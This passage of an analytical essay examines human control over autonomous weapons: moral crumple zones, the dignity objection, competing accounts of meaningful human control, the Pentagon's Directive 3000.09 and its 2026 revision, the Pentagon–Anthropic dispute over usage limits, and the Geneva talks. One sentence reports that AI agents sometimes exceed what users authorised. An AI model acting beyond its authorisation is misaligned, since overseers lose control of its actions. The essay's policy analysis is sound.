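| Attack any armoured vehicle in the province for a month | Less and less, because the officer cannot foresee what will be there or whether the attacks will still serve a purpose |
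| Deny the valley to the enemy by whatever attacks are necessary | No, if the software decides what to attack |

The second order is definite but reckless, so the officer is fully responsible for it. The fourth is different because the officer could not have said before launch what the weapon would attack. An order therefore stops expressing the officer's will when the software begins to determine what the order means. This can also happen gradually when an order covers a large area for a long time.

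An officer can also hand over the willing before launch, by accepting limits that planning software proposes without checking them.

Even a precise order raises a problem for Wood's view if circumstances change after it is given. At 3 p.m. the officer learns about the bus and wants the attack to stop, but the munition carries on, extending the will the officer had an hour earlier. Wood would say that nobody fully controls outcomes, since circumstances can change even while a bullet is in flight. That answer works well for a bullet, but it is less convincing for a weapon that flies for two hours.

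### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" in 2019 for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Unlike a responsibility gap, where there is nobody to blame, a moral crumple zone puts the blame on largely the wrong person.

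DiNapoli illustrates this with the *John S. McCain* collision mentioned earlier. The ship's steering system was in a backup mode that let other stations take control. Control moved to one of them by accident, the crew became confused, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker. The Navy later charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. By the end of 2019, nobody responsible for developing or installing the system had faced any known consequences.

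The case shows how easily an inquiry can stop at the people closest to the accident. The crew did make mistakes, so the case doesn't show that operators are innocent whenever machines confuse them.

The oversight-only role can easily lead to blaming an operator who may have had little chance to stop the attack. If a munition hits a bus, the records will show that a named operator was on duty, saw the picture and did not press abort. They may not show as clearly that the dive took four seconds, that the operator was also watching nine other munitions, or that experiments had found that supervisors miss errors. An army could even keep an overseer mainly to have someone to blame.

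An officer who sets parameters can end up in the same position if the manufacturer has concealed a weakness in the software. Schmitt and Thurnher call it "spurious" to suggest that designers risk war-crimes charges unless they design a weapon specifically to commit such crimes. They may well be right about criminal law, but an army needs other ways to hold designers and senior planners to account, such as contract penalties or loss of command.

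A fair inquiry would first establish how much time, information and authority the operator had, and then examine what the operator did. It would also establish who decided how many weapons one person had to watch.

### The dignity objection

Some critics would reject an autonomous weapon even if it obeyed the law and its commander accepted full responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the objection that human beings should make the decisions about people's lives, bodies and property in war. A person attacked by a machine cannot appeal to the humanity they share with the people on the other side. The objection applies to enemy soldiers, whom the law often allows an army to kill, as well as to civilians, and better software would not answer it.

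Wood replies that the people who set the targets and limits decide who lives or dies, while machines only carry out processes. This answers the complaint that a machine has taken over a moral choice, but a victim could still object that no person considered them, even as a shape on a screen.

Another reply is that many accepted weapons give their victims no chance to appeal to anyone. A mine cannot recognise surrender, and the US Navy's Phoenix missile could hit an aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away. But the crew who fired the missile had chosen that aircraft, and the comparison with mines is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks mines are also wrong.

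Human Rights Watch also worried that machines would feel no compassion for civilians, and that a dictator could use them against a population that human soldiers might refuse to attack. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that emotions also lead people to commit atrocities, as in Rwanda and the Balkans, and that a machine does not seek revenge for dead comrades. This is a fair reply to the claim that human soldiers are always safer for civilians, but it does not remove the worry about dictators, because machines could not refuse such an order.

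The dignity objection is weakest against a munition that attacks only unoccupied radars and strongest against one that targets people. It is also hard to defend as an absolute rule. If requiring a person's approval would lead to ten more civilian deaths, the families of those ten might not feel that the requirement had respected the victims' dignity.

Having an overseer partly answers the objection, because a person who sees a crew climb out of a vehicle with their hands up can abort the attack. An officer who only sets parameters has to write a rule in advance for handling surrender and hope that the camera detects the surrender when it happens.

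### Accounts of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is supposed to deal with all these concerns by requiring real rather than nominal control over force, but its supporters disagree about what makes control real.

Roff and Moyes start from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not in control. They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely human action and accountability. In their view, a person must start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and either a person or another system must be able to intervene in time.

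They also insist that people apply legal judgment to every attack at the tactical level, where the fighting happens. A general's order for a whole campaign would not be enough, and a weapon would need a person's order to go from one attack to the next.

It is hard to say what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes concede that an attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and that the law sets no practical boundary. Three munitions searching one valley for two hours might be making a single attack, but a hundred searching a province for a month surely would not be. Wood thinks the law allows a fairly broad reading of the word. Roff and Moyes fear that as weapons cover more ground, armies will interpret it more and more broadly, until commanders know almost nothing about the places they are attacking. Their worry is reasonable, and limits on how large an area weapons may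 search, and for how long, would address it more directly than an argument over the word "attack".

Wood sets out and criticises two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. *Tracking* means the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. *Tracing* means at least one person has a proper moral understanding of what the system does, so that its actions can be traced back to that person. Tracing might require an officer who understands the munition over the valley and the risk to farmers there. Tracking would require the munition to hold fire when a bus arrives or the attack no longer has a purpose.

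Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adapt to everything that matters morally. Wood objects that a thermostat is under its owner's control even though it cannot recognize moral reasons. If a colleague with a medical condition visits a cold office and falls ill, the owner is at fault for forgetting to turn up the heating.

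The example both supports and weakens Wood's argument. It shows that a person can control a device that does not track reasons, but the colleague still gets ill. The ability to respond to an unexpected visitor is one of the main things people want from control over a weapon.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single rule for all weapons. They think that human control should prevent unlawful attacks when the weapon malfunctions, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent decides about people's lives. By default, a person should choose each target, with or without suggestions from software. States could agree on exceptions:

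- A person could merely approve the software's choice when planners had already picked the target, or in places such as deserts and the high seas after confirming that no civilians were there.
- A veto could be enough for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome.
- Setting mission goals beforehand, with no later human involvement, would never be enough.

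Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would all be reasons for closer control, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would not accept either reduced human role for the munition over the valley.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its guiding standard for AI that helps to develop, select and attack targets. He thinks it already applies such a standard in practice, but disjointedly. He would judge the whole system of people and machines, and would count design and testing as sources of control as well as decisions during an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want design and training to support control, but they insist that a person must at least be able to veto each attack. DiNapoli's approach may allow limits that people set beforehand, but it is less accepting of a token veto. He quotes Thurnher, who wrote in 2012 that oversight is ineffective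 if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp".

| Account | Oversight only | Mission parameters only |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and Thurnher | Acceptable if the use meets the legal duties | Acceptable on the same terms, but harder to justify as time passes |
| Wood | Acceptable unless the overseer just defers to the machine | Acceptable with narrow limits and a competent user |
| Roff and Moyes | Only within an attack that a person has ordered | Only for one attack, with current information and some way to intervene |
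| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Perhaps, if the overseer has time to respond to moral reasons | Generally unacceptable |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Only for defending occupied sites or vehicles | Unacceptable |
| DiNapoli | Acceptable if the overseer can exercise real judgment | Possibly acceptable, depending on the controls in the whole system |

The verdicts for Roff and Moyes, for DiNapoli, and for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven on oversight are inferred from the conditions these writers set.

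Amoroso and Tamburrini give the clearest answers, but their ranking of the two roles does not always match the danger to people. Under their rules, a human veto could be enough for weapons defending occupied sites, yet Patriot batteries doing that in 2003 shot down two friendly aircraft. A munition that spends 20 minutes searching an empty stretch of sea for one type of naval radar would break their rule against preset goals, although it might endanger far fewer bystanders. Their exceptions already depend on where a weapon operates and what it attacks, and could also cover a few short missions in which nobody can intervene.

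## What governments accept, and what they have failed to agree

An army needs a rule on human control before it buys an autonomous weapon, even if philosophers and lawyers still disagree about what counts as control. The American rules are public and fairly detailed, and they allow both reduced human roles under different conditions. Other governments have disclosed much less about what they would allow. In November 2026, governments agreed to spend two more years drafting an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

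### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", but its other requirements give some idea of what the drafters wanted. The services must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The controls must make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take itself. Operators need training in the weapon's limitations and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

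None of these rules requires a person to approve each attack. An officer who limits the munition over the valley to a type of vehicle, an area on the map and a period of two hours could meet the standard, as long as the munition works as the officer expects.

The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of them calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which is harder to reconcile with a weapon that operators cannot contact. A munition without a radio link might comply by switching itself off when it detects a fault, but it will not detect one if its software has mistaken a tractor for an air-defence vehicle.

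For most autonomous weapons, the main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. The vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again before troops can use it in operations. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target.

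Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks, and that target only equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend drones or uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

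| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| A munition that can attack only vehicles an operator has selected | No |
| The same munition with a second mode, in which the operator has only a veto | Yes, even if the operator always uses the first mode |
| A munition that hunts for vehicles within preset limits | Yes |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at its own crewed ship | No |
| A supervised gun that fires at people approaching a base | Yes |
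| A naval mine | The directive does not apply |

The Pentagon routinely accepts limiting the human role to a veto in local defence against equipment, but senior officials must consider each type of weapon that operates within preset limits. Restricting targets to equipment does not rule out killing people, because a crewed aircraft is still equipment. The British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 would have counted as equipment.

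The reviewers approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone launches it, without knowing where it will be used or which civilians will be nearby. They have to review it again only if the software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption without a review. For example, they could not turn a base's supervised missile-defence gun on approaching infantry.

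The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The requirement for appropriate human judgment would still apply, but the reviewing officials would not check whether a weapon meets it.

Pentagon officials often describe these rules as stricter than they are. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, so the official's description is accurate only if launching a weapon or switching it on counts as being in the loop.

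Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, came closer to the directive's wording when he promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to Bloomberg News. His promise is still ambiguous, because a "targeting decision" could mean choosing a type of vehicle or choosing a particular one.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order is part of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to adapt commercial and open-source technology.

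The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. It may have missed the deadline or finished a new version without releasing it, as happened with the targeting doctrine in April. So it is unclear what, if anything, has changed, and the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

A revision could reduce the human role without changing the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". For example, it could extend the exemption for supervised weapons, which covers local defence, to attacks on enemy territory. A revision could instead shorten the paperwork without changing the human role. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not very worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

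Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was more worried. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also raised the less discussed danger that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally's troops or civilians, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces.

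Gallego asked six questions in the letter, mostly about how the Pentagon would protect its own troops and foreign civilians and what it had told its allies. He objected in general terms to any change that would limit human judgment, but none of his questions was about who would approve or could stop an attack. He had received no answer when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week, although his deadline of 26 June had not passed.

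Some senators want to put limits into law, where the Pentagon could not revise them on its own. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", or from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests.

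The bill's rule on judgment borrows the directive's phrase without explaining it, so a commander who only sets parameters could still comply. Incident reports could be more useful than this rule, because they might show whether an operator had a real chance to stop a wrong attack. The bill had not reached the Senate floor by mid-June, and both chambers would have to agree on the provisions before they could become law.

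Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, pointed out that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a weaker one for leaving out the human role, because the question of whether someone can stop an attack does not change with each new model.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

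The Pentagon also ran into a limit set by one of its suppliers. In March 2025 it began using Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses" of the model. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

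On 4 March 2026 Hegseth notified the company that he had designated it a supply chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using its technology in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon says it should decide, within the law, how to use software it has bought. It feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by the contract. Anthropic did not want its products used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and it argues that the government retaliated against the company for speaking out about AI safety.

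Both sides have a reasonable concern. An army cannot easily plan an operation around software that may refuse part of the job. But a manufacturer may know better than its customer where the software fails, and AI developers have disclosed that their agents sometimes exceed what users authorised.

The dispute is hard to reconcile with the assurance that a human is always in the loop. If the Pentagon meant that a person approves every strike, Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare would have restricted it very little. Perhaps the Pentagon wanted to avoid limits on future weapons, or objected on principle to a company having a say. The limit did not keep Claude out of combat. NOTUS notes reports that the model helped to orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. That use would presumably comply with the limit if people chose the targets.

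Hegseth had used two statutes, so the case went to two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and struck down one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

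Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request still seemed to be pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, but based this forecast on only three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

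Whichever side wins, the case will not decide whether a person must approve each attack. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still look for a supplier that sets no such limit, and Directive 3000.09 will still permit autonomous weapons.

### The text adopted in Geneva in September 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its existing protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted them by consensus in early September, in a non-binding report.

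The group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), set out in some detail what people should do. ("GGE" is short for the group of experts and "LAWS" for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

| Stage | What states should ensure |
|---|---|
| Development and preparation | Lawyers review the weapon, testers try it in realistic simulations, and operators receive training |
| Setting the limits | A person assesses the legal obligations; the weapon has limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks |
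| During the attack | The weapon stays under a responsible chain of command and cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person |
| Ending the attack | Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself |

The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it did not require anyone to approve each attack or even watch it. Either a veto or carefully set parameters could satisfy it. The munition over the valley might meet this standard even if nobody could recall it, because it flies to an empty hillside and self-destructs at the end of its two hours.

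The draft prohibited using a weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. This would probably have ruled out an order to deny the valley to the enemy by whatever attacks are necessary. The rule against significant changes to mission parameters would also have barred planning software from redrawing the box or adding lorries to the target list mid-flight.

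Another provision advised states to use these weapons only against "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out aiming them at soldiers. But it was one of several measures that states "should" take, so governments have considerable freedom not to follow it.

Human Rights Watch (2026) considers the September version weaker in several respects. The text still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, but Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final text does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, in The Straits Times, reported that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

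Dropping predictability from the text matters most for people who only set parameters. An overseer can sometimes correct a weapon that behaves unexpectedly, but an officer who has already launched it depends on having predicted its behaviour correctly. The law of war still requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but the new text contains less guidance on what those are.

The September text also describes the weapons it covers. Before the group adopted the text, the chair put his interpretation of that description on record. According to a United Nations machine transcript of the session, he considered a weapon's capability decisive, whatever its designers intended it for. By this reading, a munition that can select and attack targets by itself would count as autonomous even if its operator always used the approval mode.

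The chair also explained that the people planning or carrying out an attack have selected a target if they have identified a particular formation, but not if they have specified only a class of targets and the system picks from it. This closely matches the American distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. Both leave the difficulty that Just Security illustrated with tanks that scatter before the drones arrive.

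### National positions and the Red Cross proposals

Turkey was the most explicit about setting parameters. Just before the text was due for adoption, the Turkish delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgment did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. She added that one paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. Her examples were self-protection and navigation, so Turkey was not necessarily claiming the same freedom for every kind of attack.

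Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Its delegate told a September meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under this position, Russia could describe the planning before the Zaporizhzhia strike as human control, even though nobody could call off the drone that killed three people.

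China has proposed a much narrower definition of the weapons a treaty should cover, one that excludes any weapon a person can stop. A treaty using that definition would not restrict the oversight-only role, however little time the overseer had, or cover a munition with preset limits and a working recall signal. China still joined the consensus on the September text, which describes the weapons more broadly, but this committed it to little because the text allows that description to be changed later.

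The United Kingdom supported more work under the convention, based on the law of war, and wanted to preserve the September consensus, but its statement at the meeting gave no view on either human role, oversight or setting the mission. Austria's delegate called for negotiations on a binding protocol and said that people must always remain in control, but "control" can mean anything from approving each strike to setting limits in advance.

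In November, Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing a plan for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. That opposition does not show what Israel permits its own forces to do, but an Israeli company openly sells the Harpy as a fully autonomous weapon against radars, so Israel evidently does not always object to parameter-setting.

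The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed the most specific limits. In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would restrict the others to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks or radars. A farmhouse can become a lawful target while enemy soldiers fire from it, but an autonomous weapon would still not be allowed to attack it. The ICRC also wants human supervision of these weapons and limits on the area and duration of their use.

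The rule on military objectives would permit attacks on the air-defence vehicles in the valley. It would exclude Deveraux's proposal to attack any three vehicles on a supply road, because such vehicles are not military by nature. The proposals would restrict the mission-parameter role more than oversight. If supervision means someone must be able to intervene during the attack, even a small box and a two-hour limit would not be enough.

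| | Oversight only | Mission parameters only |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed; no senior review for local defence against equipment | Allowed, normally after senior review |
| Russia | For each state to decide | For each state to decide |
| Turkey | Apparently allowed | Allowed for at least some functions |
| China | Outside its definition if the overseer can stop the weapon | Outside its definition if someone can still stop the weapon; otherwise unclear |
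| United Kingdom | Not specified in its September statement | Not specified in its September statement |
| Israel | No general position apparent from the talks | Apparently accepted for some weapons, such as the Harpy |
| Red Cross | Possible against military equipment, within limits; never against people | Doubtful against equipment; never against people |

Several of these judgments are inferences, because diplomats mostly argue about definitions and legal force and seldom specify how much time an overseer must have to abort an attack. A government can therefore endorse human control in Geneva without committing to any particular role for humans.

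### The Review Conference of November 2026

The member states met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them, and about 100 countries supported having binding rules fairly soon.

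The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision that the other 127 want. Advocacy groups blamed Russia in particular for obstruction, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the states agreed to the weaker "elaborate" for their work on an instrument over the next two years.

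A mandate to negotiate would have committed governments to bargaining over a treaty. Under the new mandate, the experts will instead develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. It could become a binding protocol or a set of guidelines. A government that opposes a treaty can take part in the drafting for two years and object to binding force at the end.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reported. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

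The mandate is a modest step forward because the experts now have an agreed text to work from and a deadline. In the meantime, it adds no limits on autonomous weapons beyond those in existing law and national rules. Armies may also have bought many more of these weapons by 2028, and governments are usually reluctant to ban weapons they have recently bought.

In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. They could try to write a treaty outside the convention, without a Russian veto, though Russia has already called using another forum counterproductive. Such a treaty could be stricter about both human roles, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel, which opposed binding rules in November, would probably stay out.
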